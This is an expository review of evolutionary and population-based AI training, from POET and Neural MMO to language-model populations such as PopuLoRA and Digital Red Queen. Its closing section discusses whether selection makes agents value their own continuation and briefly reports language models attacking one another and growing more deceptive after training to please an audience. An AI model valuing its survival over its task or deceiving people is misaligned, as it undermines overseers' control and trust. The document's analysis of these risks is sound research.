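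In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) let the walkers' bodies evolve too. Each course had a population of 192 walkers with different legs and networks, and each parent was the best of five walkers picked at random. This replaced ES with real selection inside each pair. The walkers developed more varied bodies than those trained only on flat ground or on a fixed rotation of five kinds of course, but the walkers trained on the rotation coped better with a wide range of new courses.

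Other researchers replaced the population of agents with a single agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) presents ACCEL, which evolves courses to expose that agent's weaknesses. ACCEL produced a walker that did well on many kinds of course, and it needed less computing than POET. With only one agent, however, there is no competition between agents for a place. A survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), lists further successors, including one in which a language model designs the environments.

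### Competition for places

POET's agents meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They have different weights, a copy walks just as its original did, and agents that score well tend to leave more copies. An agent gains a descendant when it beats the resident of another course or is copied onto a newly admitted one. It loses its place if an agent from another course beats it or its own course becomes too old. A transfer therefore replaces one lineage with another on the receiving course.

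Each agent walks alone and cannot hinder another, and agents don't compete for food as they do in Neural MMO. An agent's score on a course doesn't depend on the other agents, which determine only whether that score is high enough to hold a place there. For example, a resident with 250 points keeps its place until another agent scores 260.

The process is more like the colonisation of volcanic islands. New islands rise near old ones, and their first inhabitants often come from the nearest shore. Immigrants that are better suited to an island may displace the species already there. Eventually the island erodes and sinks, and any species that lived only there dies out. POET makes colonisation much easier than it is in nature, because the program takes a copy of every agent to every course and leaves the original in place.

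POET holds a separate contest for each course, so an agent needs to be the best in only one place, as on islands. XLand uses common validation tasks, which allow a single strong agent to spread through the whole population. An agent that walked best everywhere could still take over every course in POET, but this did not happen. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all the others, they found mostly specialists. Agents did badly on much later courses and had limited success even on earlier ones.

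The family tree of the courses also kept many deep branches, whereas in most simulated evolution one type eventually replaces the rest. But the agents may be more closely related than the courses are, since transfers can move agents between branches.

POET's courses vary, and they pass the numbers that define them to their offspring with small changes. They also differ in fitness, because a course whose agent never reaches 200 points has no offspring. But success does not affect when a course is removed, so one that no agent can solve stays as long as one that has produced many others. Selection therefore affects only how many offspring a course has, not how long it lasts.

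POET meets the strict definition of co-evolution, unlike XLand and AlphaStar's later league. The courses determine which agents win places on them, and the agents determine which courses reproduce and which new ones enter the population. Their relationship is closer to that of a flower and its pollinator than to an arms race between predator and prey, because a course can reproduce only after its agent has learned to walk it well, and its offspring may give that agent another course to occupy.

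### Good enough or best

A minimal criterion and a ranking select for different things. Suppose the agents on four courses score 190, 205, 240 and 320. POET excludes the first course from reproduction because its score is below the threshold, and gives the other three an equal chance of becoming parents. If it always chose the highest-scoring course, it would breed from the fourth, which is probably the easiest, and the list would fill with easy courses. If it always chose the lowest-scoring course, it would favour courses that no agent can walk. The threshold removes failures without favouring easier or harder courses among the rest, so different kinds of course can persist.

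POET took this idea from an earlier system in which mazes evolved alongside programs that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one program solved it, and a program could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) reports that Kenneth Stanley, who helped develop both systems, also stresses limited resources, which stopped all the programs from crowding onto the easiest maze. In POET, the limit is one agent per course. Wang and colleagues add pressure to improve on a solution, which programs in the maze system did not face once they had solved a maze. POET keeps training its agents, so it can also admit courses that no agent has solved yet.

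Dharna and colleagues' maze game used a minimal criterion to exclude levels that a random player could win or that a planning program could not. When they removed the criterion, the levels became much more alike. In the version with one door, the share of levels solved was 83 and 90 per cent in two runs with the criterion, and 61 per cent in one run without it. Some of the fall may be due to impossible levels, which the criterion would have excluded.

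POET gives the place on each course to the agent that scores highest there, so the result depends heavily on how agents are scored. In some of the maze runs, killing a monster earned as much as picking up the key or opening the door. An agent that killed two monsters could therefore replace one that had killed a single monster, although it was no closer to winning the game. When Dharna and colleagues rewarded agents mainly for reaching the door quickly, transfers became less common and the agents solved more levels.

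Other systems combine the two approaches. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) evolves language models together with the tasks that test them. A minimal criterion removes models that produce gibberish and tasks that no model can solve. The program then keeps the best model. It compares each of the others with the most similar models that outperform it, and fills most of the remaining places with those that differ strongly. A mediocre model can survive if it solves problems that the better ones do not, much as a specialist in POET can keep its place on a single course.

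## What does death remove in Neural MMO?

Neural MMO is a simulated world in which many agents search for food and water and can kill one another. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) modelled it on massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which large numbers of people play in one persistent world. They wanted to recreate on a small scale the competition for limited resources that shaped life on Earth. Because its agents can starve or be killed, Neural MMO looks much more like a struggle for existence than POET, whose walkers never meet. But death removes only an agent's simulated body, while the network that controlled the body remains and learns from the death.

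### Food, water and fighting

The world is a map of square tiles. New agents appear along its edges with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 points of health. At each time step, or tick, an agent can move one tile and make one attack, and it uses one unit of food and one of water. When either runs out, the agent loses one point of health per tick, or two if both have run out. An agent that found no food or water would die after about 37 ticks.

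An agent gets 5 units of food by stepping onto a forest tile. This strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each tick. An agent standing next to water gets 5 units of water, and the source never runs out. A single agent survives easily, but a crowd can eat the forest faster than it regrows.

Agents can also attack each other, and the attacker takes one unit of food and one of water from its victim for every point of damage. A close-range attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent at once. Two weaker attacks work from further away, and one of them freezes the victim for two ticks.

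### How the program handles a death

Suarez and colleagues group the agents into species, which they also call populations. All members of a species share one set of weights. At each tick, the program goes through four steps:

1. If the world has room, it adds one new agent and picks its species at random, with equal odds for each.
2. Every agent acts and receives a reward of 1 for each tick it is alive.
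3. The program removes the bodies of agents that have died.
4. It updates the weights of each species, using the experience of all its members, including the dead ones.

In practice the program collects experience for a while before each update. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that lives for T ticks earns a total of

(1 − 0.99ᵀ) / (1 − 0.99) = 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ)

This comes to 31 for a life of 37 ticks and 63 for a life of 100. An agent that dies stops earning reward but receives no separate penalty. The next update makes the moves that led to an early death less likely. If one agent starves after walking into a barren corner, every member of its species becomes a little less likely to go there, including those that appear later. It is like losing a life in an arcade game, where the character disappears but the player remains and may have learned something.

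*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the platform, where the default reward is −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. This favours the same behaviour as the earlier reward. With the same discount, the discounted total for a life of T ticks is −0.99ᵀ. Multiplying this by 100 and adding 100 gives the earlier total, so both rewards rank any two lives in the same order.

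With several species, Neural MMO has variation, because the species' weights differ, and heredity, because each new agent gets an exact copy of its species' current weights. But it lacks differential fitness, since each species is equally likely to supply the next agent however long its members live, and no species can die out. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, as it is for AlphaStar's main agents, and all the improvement comes from learning. The standard agents of 2021 all share one set of weights, so they lack variation too.

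A species whose members live longer has more of them alive at any moment. Suppose two species each supply half of the new agents, and their members live for 50 and 150 ticks on average. The second species then makes up three quarters of the living agents, so it eats more of the food and collects more experience to learn from. Its share stays at three quarters because it still supplies only half of the new agents. If its members instead left three times as many offspring as the first species' members, its share would grow with every generation.

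### More agents and more species

Competition still changed what the agents learned. Suarez and colleagues found that, on a fixed map, agents explored more when more of them lived there at once. A single species tended to follow one long path into the map, whereas eight species spread out along many shorter paths in different areas.

Ecologists would call this niche formation. In nature, species can diverge this way because individuals that avoid competitors leave more offspring. In Neural MMO, each species learned where its own members lived longest, given where the others were. The evidence is mainly maps of where the agents went, and the pattern was clearest when meeting other agents was a disadvantage. When agents trained on many random maps instead of one, those in small and large populations all explored well, and the effect of population size was harder to see.

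Suarez and colleagues compared agents from different training runs by borrowing a practice from online games, whose operators sometimes merge the players of two servers. They trained one, two, four and eight species in worlds that held up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. They then put the agents from two runs into the same world and measured how long each group lived. Agents from the larger run always lived longer, whatever the size of the merged population.

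Every species trained on the same number of lives, so extra training doesn't explain this result. The larger runs were even at a disadvantage, because each update divided a fixed amount of experience among more species. But the number of agents and the number of species rose together, so we can't tell from the tournament which of them helped.

The 2021 experiments varied only the number of agents, with combat switched off. After a day of training, agents from worlds that held up to 4 agents looked for food only near their starting points, while those from worlds that held up to 256 covered the whole map. When the researchers put agents from small populations into crowded worlds, many starved.

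When Suarez and colleagues enabled combat, agents rewarded only for survival learned skills in sequence. They first learned to find food and explore, then to fight each other, and later to attack harmless computer-controlled characters, which carry useful equipment. Average lifetime rose at first, then fell as the agents became better fighters and so more dangerous to each other.

Two hand-written programs show the same effect without any learning. One only searches for food, while the other searches in the same way but can also fight weaker agents and flee from stronger ones. In small worlds each filled with copies of one program, the first program's agents lived for 252 ticks on average and the second's for 77. A falling average lifetime is therefore poor evidence that agents have become less capable. The average score in rock-paper-scissors is similarly uninformative about skill, since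 it stays at zero however well the players play.

### Fighting among agents with the same weights

Suarez and colleagues remark in the 2019 paper that agents cannot out-compete members of their own species because they share weights, so they tend to look for areas that can feed the whole species. This is right as a point about selection, because if one member starves another, the survivor has the same weights as the agent that died.

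Members of a species may still attack each other, because each agent's reward depends only on its own survival. Suppose an agent robs a member of its own species and lives 5 ticks longer, while the victim dies 20 ticks sooner. The species has lost 15 ticks of life, but training credits the attack with the attacker's gain. The victim's loss counts against the victim's own actions, such as coming too close. Both updates change the same weights, so the network gets better at robbing and at avoiding robbers.

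The 2021 results support this. All the agents shared one network, yet on the smaller maps each agent killed one other on average.

Natural selection would work against the same attack between genetically identical animals. Inclusive fitness, a measure used in biology, counts an action's effects on relatives as well as on the actor, weighted by how closely related they are. If the attacker gains 5 and its identical victim loses 20, the net effect is −15. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds this idea into the reward, tests it in simple games played on networks, and names Neural MMO as the next environment to try.

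An earlier attempt at shared interests had modest results. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues put 128 agents into teams of four that shared rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers stopped teammates from fighting each other and added a reward for attacking outsiders. After those changes, the agents split into pairs and fought other pairs.

### From survival to set tasks

Later versions made the world richer without making death more final. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a world that is never reset during training, so forest that one agent eats may still be missing when its successors arrive. An agent can attack its neighbours to "cull the competition", but killing them removes only their bodies, not the policies that control them.

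The platform was later used for a series of competitions. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them. In each world, 16 teams of eight agents tried to survive as long as possible while a deadly fog closed in. Contestants made 1,651 submissions. Each contestant's team faced 15 teams supplied by the organisers in one track and 15 other contestants' teams in the other. Few entries did well until the organisers published their own trained agent, after which submissions became more frequent and better. Any selection took place outside the simulation, when contestants decided which programs to keep and improve.

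*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the best entries did not use all of the game's systems and that agents within a team specialised little. The developers think the likely cause is that a goal as broad as survival always favours a few dominant strategies. Their new version lets researchers set specific tasks, such as equipping a whole team with armour and weapons, and evaluates agents on tasks they have not seen before.

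Most recent work has followed this direction. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a contest with 128 agents and many tasks, and *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) trains one set of weights to play several small games built on the platform. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of Neural MMO without combat to study how to make game maps fair.

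### Letting success change the numbers

A different design links an agent's success to the number of agents of its kind. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population grows when its income rises. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to species of agents that live on separate islands. As in Neural MMO, the members of a species share one network, which learns from all their experience. When a species earns more reward on one island than on others, the program sends more of its members there in later rounds.

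Each species has a weight wᵢ for every island i, which determines the share μᵢ of its members that live there. Let φᵢ be the average reward of the species on that island and φ̄ its average over all the islands. Leaving out a term that keeps some members on every island, the weight changes by

αμᵢ(φᵢ − φ̄)

where α is a step size. This is the ordinary gradient update that Hennes and colleagues compared with the replicator equation, with islands in place of moves. The species as a whole learns where to live.

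Leibo and colleagues fixed the total size of each species to limit computing power. If a species has 240 members, an increase of 30 on one island means 30 fewer elsewhere. A species that did badly everywhere would still have 240 members, so success changes local numbers, but no species can displace another overall. The researchers describe the method as a model of migration.

Changing the number of agents nevertheless helped them discover things they would otherwise have missed. In the game Clamity, an agent starts as a swimming larva and can settle at any time to become a clam, after which it filters food but can't move. Rich feeding grounds lie more than ten steps away, out of sight. A lone learner loses a little food with every step it delays settling, so it learns to settle immediately and never finds the rich grounds. But clams whose shells touch get nothing. As more agents arrive on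 an island, settling at the start stops being worthwhile, and they have to swim further out.

Leibo and colleagues tested each trained agent alone. Those trained in groups of changing size consistently went to the rich feeding grounds. Agents trained alone did not, even with an extra reward for curiosity. Agents trained in a constant crowd of 32 also found the feeding grounds, though apparently less reliably, and they later went back to settling immediately. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from crowding, while the changes in group size made the discovery more reliable.

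In a second game, animals earned more by eating one kind of shrub repeatedly, and each kind of shrub slowed the growth of the other. Specialists in one kind therefore helped specialists in the other by clearing the competing plants. Four species of 240 members each earned more than one species of 960, both in total and per animal. A single network would have had to learn both diets and when to follow each. The four species also had four networks, which may account for part of their advantage.

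### Letting death end a lineage

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) removed reward and gradient updates. Each agent has its own small network, with 2,445 weights that stay the same throughout its life. An agent's energy falls steadily and rises when it eats. If its energy stays high enough for 140 steps, it produces an offspring beside it, with slightly altered weights, and can then reproduce again. It dies if its energy stays too low for 200 steps or if it lives longer than 650 steps.

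When an agent dies, its exact weights are lost unless an unaltered copy exists, which is very unlikely. Only its descendants carry on similar weights. Variation, heredity and differential fitness are all present, and nobody ranks the agents or chooses the parents. As in POET, an agent must meet a standard to reproduce, but in Neural MMO the standard is whether it can feed itself on food that other agents are also eating.

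Populations could now die out. The researchers had to adjust the settings to find a stable world, and even then the population collapsed in three of five runs. In a run that lasted, agents first multiplied and ate most of the food. Their numbers then rose and fell with the food supply, much as predator numbers do with their prey. Two foraging strategies coexisted in that run. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed near a patch of food and let it spread. In another surviving run, nearly all the agents were travellers, because the population had stripped the map of large patches.

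Hamon and colleagues then took 50 agents from the first run and tested each alone with different amounts of food. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce, which lets a patch regrow. Chance could account for two or three of the nine. When agents could reproduce during the test, average consumption rose as newcomers appeared, then later fell again. The researchers suggest that restraint might have evolved because it left food for relatives, since offspring are born next to their parents, but they did not test this.

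Engineers who want capable agents have a good reason to avoid this kind of death. In Neural MMO, a single life can improve tens of thousands of weights at once, and the next agent starts with the improved weights. In Hamon and colleagues' world, an agent's life affects the next generation's weights only through the number of offspring the agent leaves.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, tried to make up for this with a large population. They point out that Neural MMO has no inheritance between generations, and they built a world with births, deaths and mutation that can hold more than 60,000 agents. Agents need water, energy and biomass, a material whose total amount is fixed. Parents must pass biomass to their offspring, and a dead agent's biomass stays where the agent died.

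On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, death removed a variant and also changed the environment for the survivors. Agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back to water. Their bodies piled up on the beach, leaving less and less biomass in the sea for the others. In one run with agents without a sense of direction, this continued until the last one died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with agents with a built-in compass, some began to walk inland, eat what the dead had left and return to the water, and they cleared the beach within about 50,000 steps. This foraging evolved in every run with a compass on maps of at least 256 by 256 tiles. On smaller maps, with fewer agents, it evolved less reliably, and populations were more likely to die out before it appeared.

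## How are language models trained in competing populations?

Hamon and colleagues could give every agent its own network because the networks were tiny. A language model has billions of parameters, so even a small population of them takes a lot of memory. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) save memory by training small add-ons to one shared model. They note that earlier self-play with language models involved at most three agents. In other experiments, the population consists of programs that a language model writes.

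Researchers use "self-play" and "co-evolution" for three different arrangements:

- One model plays against itself, and its weights change.
- Several models train against one another, and the weights of each change.
- A fixed model writes and revises programs. The programs compete, while the model's own weights stay the same.

### One model playing itself

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on six games, including Connect Four and a simple form of poker. After a batch of games, the program scored each move by how often it had led to a win. If the model made a move 20 times in the same position and won 14 of those games, the move scored 0.7. Training then made moves that scored above 0.5 more likely and the others less likely.

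The researchers compared self-play with training against a random player and against a search program set to six strengths. Self-play improved the model most. Before training, the model won 57 per cent of games against the random player and 5 per cent against the strongest search program. It won about half its games against itself, which gave it the most balanced mix of good and bad moves to learn from. The trained model won 55 per cent of games against GPT-4, a much larger model.

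*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for team games. A model that controlled both teams improved as quickly at first as one that played a single seat against a fixed, stronger model. Over longer training, the fixed opponent led to more stable progress and better results in games the model had not practised. The findings may be compatible, because the strongest search programs left the model in the other study almost no wins to learn from, whereas the model facing a fixed opponent here already won 57 per cent of its training games at the start.

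Neither experiment involves selection, because the model has one successor after each update and its frozen teammates and opponents have none.

### When variety is only apparent

A model can also train on problems it generates. In a method called R-Zero, two copies of a model take turns training. The Challenger writes maths questions and the Solver answers them. This is a borderline case of one model playing itself, because the copies start out identical but develop separately.

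The Solver answers each question several times, and the Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the answers agree. The reward is 0.5 if 5 out of 10 answers agree and 0.1 if 9 agree. The Challenger also loses reward for writing questions with similar wording in the same batch.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell during training even though the questions became more repetitive. The share of new questions that another language model judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71 to 84 per cent. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for example, can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. The Challenger also returned to questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty did not cover. The Solver's average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

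Li and colleagues' own method, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare two questions, it converts each into a short program that would solve it, so changing the animals or vehicles in a question has little effect on the comparison. It also mixes old questions into the Solver's training. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59 to 53 per cent, and the Solver's average score reached 52.6 after five rounds. The memory has a similar effect to the frozen players in a league.

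R-Diverse selects questions but not models. The Challenger and the Solver each keep their place however badly they do.

### Several models trained against one another

The simplest case of joint training is the baseline in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), where two language models play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Both update their weights after each series of rounds, and each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. Each model's reward depends on the other's moves, but again each model has exactly one successor.

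*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to play a negotiation game against a frozen model with about 120 billion. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and its reward rose as its opponent's fell. The small model resembles a main exploiter in AlphaStar, except that its opponent, unlike AlphaStar's main agents, does not learn a defence. When the frozen opponent instead followed a strategy similar to tit for tat, the small model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more reward.

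Models can also inherit weights without any contest. *π-Play* (2026) trains a student with the help of a teacher whose weights follow the student's:

new teacher weight = (1 − τ) × old teacher weight + τ × student weight

where τ lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 1 in the teacher and 2 in the student becomes 1.1 in the teacher. The teacher inherits a little from the student at every update, whether or not the student has improved. This provides heredity, but no rival student could have taken its place as the parent.

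### How PopuLoRA replaces its weakest members

PopuLoRA makes its members compete for places in the population. They share a frozen model with 7 billion weights, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what the model does. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, for example, an adapter of the size used in PopuLoRA stores two grids of 4,000 by 32, or 256,000 numbers in total. Their product gives a correction for each of the 16 million original weights.

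The main population has four teachers and four students. Teachers write short Python programs and turn them into problems, in which a student has to work out a missing input, a missing output or the program itself. Training lasts 200 steps, each with the following stages:

1. The training program pairs each teacher with a student by prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), favouring pairs that are evenly matched.
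2. The teacher writes 72 problems, and the training program runs the code to check that it works.
3. The student attempts each valid problem eight times.
4. Teachers and students receive their rewards and update their adapters.
5. After every tenth step, the training program replaces the lowest-ranked teacher and the lowest-ranked student.

A teacher's reward for a problem is the share of the student's attempts that fail, so it earns 0.75 if the student succeeds in two of eight attempts. If every attempt fails, the teacher earns 0 instead, so it gains nothing by setting impossible problems. The teacher loses 1 point for an invalid problem. The student earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.5 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for an answer in the wrong format.

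The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Each pairing counts as a match, which the teacher wins if the student does worse than expected from their ratings. To decide which members to replace, the training program subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each rating. If the multiple is 2, a member rated 27 with an uncertainty of 3 scores 21 and ranks below a member rated 25 with an uncertainty of 1, who scores 23. This makes a member less likely to avoid replacement because of a few lucky matches.

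The replacements are altered children of top-ranked members. Some have one parent, and the training program creates them by adding random noise to the parent's adapter or removing parts of it. Others have two parents, unlike any agent in XLand. One method takes each layer of the adapter from either parent at random. Another goes beyond the second parent:

child's weight = a + η(b − a)

where a and b are the parents' weights and η lies between 1 and 1.5. If a is 1, b is 2 and η is 1.2, the child's weight is 2.2.

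In separate tests, children needed 10 to 20 more training steps to do about as well as their parents. Since the training program replaces members every 10 steps, it could discard a promising child before the child catches up.

PopuLoRA meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Members differ, children resemble their parents, and highly ranked members leave more descendants. When the training program discards an adapter, what that adapter learned survives only in its descendants. Fitness also depends on the population, because a teacher's rating depends on the students' ability and a student's rating depends on the teachers' problems. This is co-evolution in the strict sense, as in POET. But teachers compete for places only with other teachers, and they are never matched against each other.

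### How much the population adds

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared PopuLoRA with a single adapter that both wrote and solved the problems. The single adapter soon solved nearly every problem it wrote. By step 100, some of its problems used programs as trivial as multiplying a number by three. In PopuLoRA, the teachers' programs became more complex, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other. The growing complexity suggests that the teachers really changed, whereas the swings alone could have come from cycling.

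The researchers then tested every version on three sets of coding problems and seven sets of maths problems. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Training | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter in both roles | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers and four students | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Eight of each, after half as many steps | 42.6 | 42.5 |

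The shared model scored 38.8 without an adapter. The population of eight beat the single adapter by about three points, but one teacher and one student did almost as well. With only one model in each role, a better teacher could not replace a worse one. Creus Castanyer and colleagues therefore consider separating the two roles the main cause of the improvement.

The population clearly outscored the pair on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, where its members scored about 27 per cent and the pair about 17. The pair was slightly ahead on the maths tests. According to the paper's main text, the population beat the single adapter on every test, but in the detailed results it scored lower on two of the maths tests. On one of these, a set of school-level problems called GSM8K, the population scored about 84 per cent and the single adapter about 86.

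Each member received as much training as the single adapter, so the population received eight times as much in total, but the run took only 31 per cent longer because the members shared the model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not report a run with several teachers and students but no replacement, so the advantage on LiveCodeBench could come from selection or from practising with more varied partners.

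### Programs that evolve while the model stays fixed

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including those holding its opponent's code, and it loses when all its processes have crashed. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions across the memory, while others copy themselves or search for the enemy before attacking.

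The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use it for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting to survive against others that are also adapting.

A run starts with one warrior. Each round then evolves a new champion against all the earlier ones, by repeating four operations:

1. The program picks a random warrior from an archive.
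2. It gives the warrior's code to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and asks for an improved version.
3. It runs the new version against the earlier champions in 20 simulated battles.
4. It adds the new version to the archive if the matching place is empty or its occupant has a lower score.

The archive has a separate place for each combination of how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. A warrior therefore competes for a place only with others that behave similarly, much as a walker in POET has to be the best on only one course.

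The score rewards both staying alive and eliminating opponents. In a battle between two warriors, the program awards 2 points evenly over time and splits them between whichever warriors are still alive at each moment. If one warrior dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the other gets 1.5.

The warriors meet Lewontin's conditions because their code varies, a revised version resembles its parent, and a successful warrior can have many descendants. The language model that produces the mutations meets none of these conditions, since its weights do not change over the course of the battles.

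Within a round, all new warriors face the same frozen champions, so their fitness doesn't depend on one another. The set of opponents changes only when another champion joins it. Unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, champions can also be parents in later rounds, so their strategies are not lost. But old champions never adapt to new ones, and Kumar and colleagues leave the simultaneous evolution of many warriors to future work.

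### More general, and more alike

Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat 1.7 per cent of them on average. The evolved warriors together could beat or tie with 96 per cent, but each alone beat or tied with only 28 per cent on average. Most had specialised in beating the one opponent they evolved against.

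The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. A champion's generality, meaning the share of these it could beat or tie with, rose over the rounds. One of the better champions beat 80 per cent of the human-written warriors. Champions that had faced the previous ten champions formed 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than those that had faced only the latest one.

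Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against the human-written warriors. They found that champions from separate runs came to behave more alike, while their code stayed about as different as before. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which eyes or wings evolve independently in different species. The same language model wrote the code in every run, so its tendencies could have made the warriors similar, but one would then expect their code to converge as well.

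This convergence was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Champions within a run also changed less from round to round, but this is partly a result of the method, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents.

Variety within a run still mattered. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior instead of the archive, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

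*Beyond Static Evaluation* also found that adding champions to the set of opponents makes evolved programs more general. Its programs for a capture-the-flag game won 62 per cent of games against unfamiliar opponents. Programs from a method with fixed opponents and the same language model won 34 per cent, though that method used less computation. The experiments show that luck can easily decide which programs are copied. In early tests, a program's score over three games per opponent barely correlated (0.11) with its score over 20 to 40 games. The final method therefore used the short test only for rough ranking, and confirmed new champions over 20 games per opponent.

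### What is known about frontier models

It is unclear whether the companies that build the most capable language models train them in leagues, because companies seldom publish their training methods in full. The experiments described here provide no evidence that they do. The models that learned in PopuLoRA, R-Diverse and the two studies of self-play in games had at most 8 billion weights, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote warriors without learning from their battles.

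Success with small models does not reliably predict results at a larger scale either. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested PopuLoRA with only one shared model and one kind of problem, whose answers could be checked by running code. They leave open whether the same dynamics would appear with models of other sizes or on tasks with less reliable checks.

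## Does competition in training produce self-interested agents?

XLand, POET and PopuLoRA copy successful agents and discard others. Biologists explain self-interest in animals by a similar process, and Hendrycks predicts that selection will make AI systems selfish too. In Capture the Flag and some simulated ecosystems, selection has changed what agents find rewarding, but it has not clearly produced an agent that values its existence for its own sake. Language models have attacked one another in a simulation, and others have become more deceptive after training to please an audience, but in neither case did the models compete to leave descendants.

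### What would count as self-interest

Here, an agent is self-interested if it values its own continuation for reasons beyond performing its trained task. Trying to stay alive is not enough to qualify. For example, a Neural MMO agent earns reward for every tick it survives, so looking for water before it dies of thirst is part of its task.

Suppose an agent has learned to collect coins, each of which earns a reward of 1. It must choose between ten coins followed by deletion and eight coins followed by continued existence in an empty room. An agent that values only coins takes the ten. An agent that understands the choice and takes the eight has given up two coins to continue existing, which does nothing for its task. If the room contained another five coins, the second option would yield 13, so choosing it would show only that the agent values coins.

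Even taking the eight coins could be a habit. If survival nearly always led to more coins in training, the agent may have learned to avoid anything that looks like an ending. The evidence of self-interest would be stronger if, in many unfamiliar situations, the agent gave up reward to survive.

Whether an agent is self-interested also depends on what it protects. Death in Neural MMO removes an agent's body but leaves its weights intact, so an agent that avoids death may still be indifferent to a program overwriting those weights. Most agents in these experiments receive no information about overwriting.

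To show that selection produced a motive, researchers must establish that agents inherited differences in what they value and that those differences affected how many descendants they left. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) use "motivation system" to mean the mechanism by which an animal evaluates how its actions affect its fitness. Pain, for example, teaches animals to avoid many things that injure them. Batali and Grundy argue that such a system must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

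In most AI training, engineers write the equivalent of this system when they choose the reward. The reward influences what an agent learns to pursue, so an inherited reward is the closest thing in these experiments to an inborn motive.

### Rewards that evolved in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, let selection change the agents' rewards. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

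An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game, so a single reward for the final result does little to show which actions helped. The researchers therefore based rewards on 13 events that the game registers, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. Each agent had its own weight for each event. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, but the researchers fixed their signs, so that capturing a flag, for instance, always earned a positive reward and being tagged always earned a negative one.

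Thirty agents trained together, mostly with and against others of similar skill. Under PBT, the program regularly compared pairs of agents by their estimated chances of winning, and a losing agent received the better agent's network, training settings and reward weights. Each inherited reward weight then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent.

This population meets Lewontin's conditions, and each agent's fitness depends on the others. Unlike XLand's learners, these agents played one another, and the results determined which ones were copied.

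Jaderberg and colleagues plotted how three of the 13 weights changed. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, and towards the end of training they defended their own base more.

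The evolved rewards helped the agents play well. Agents trained by self-play with a reward only for winning learned nothing. Agents rewarded with the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players, while agents with evolved rewards clearly surpassed those players. Teams of two agents with evolved rewards captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people.

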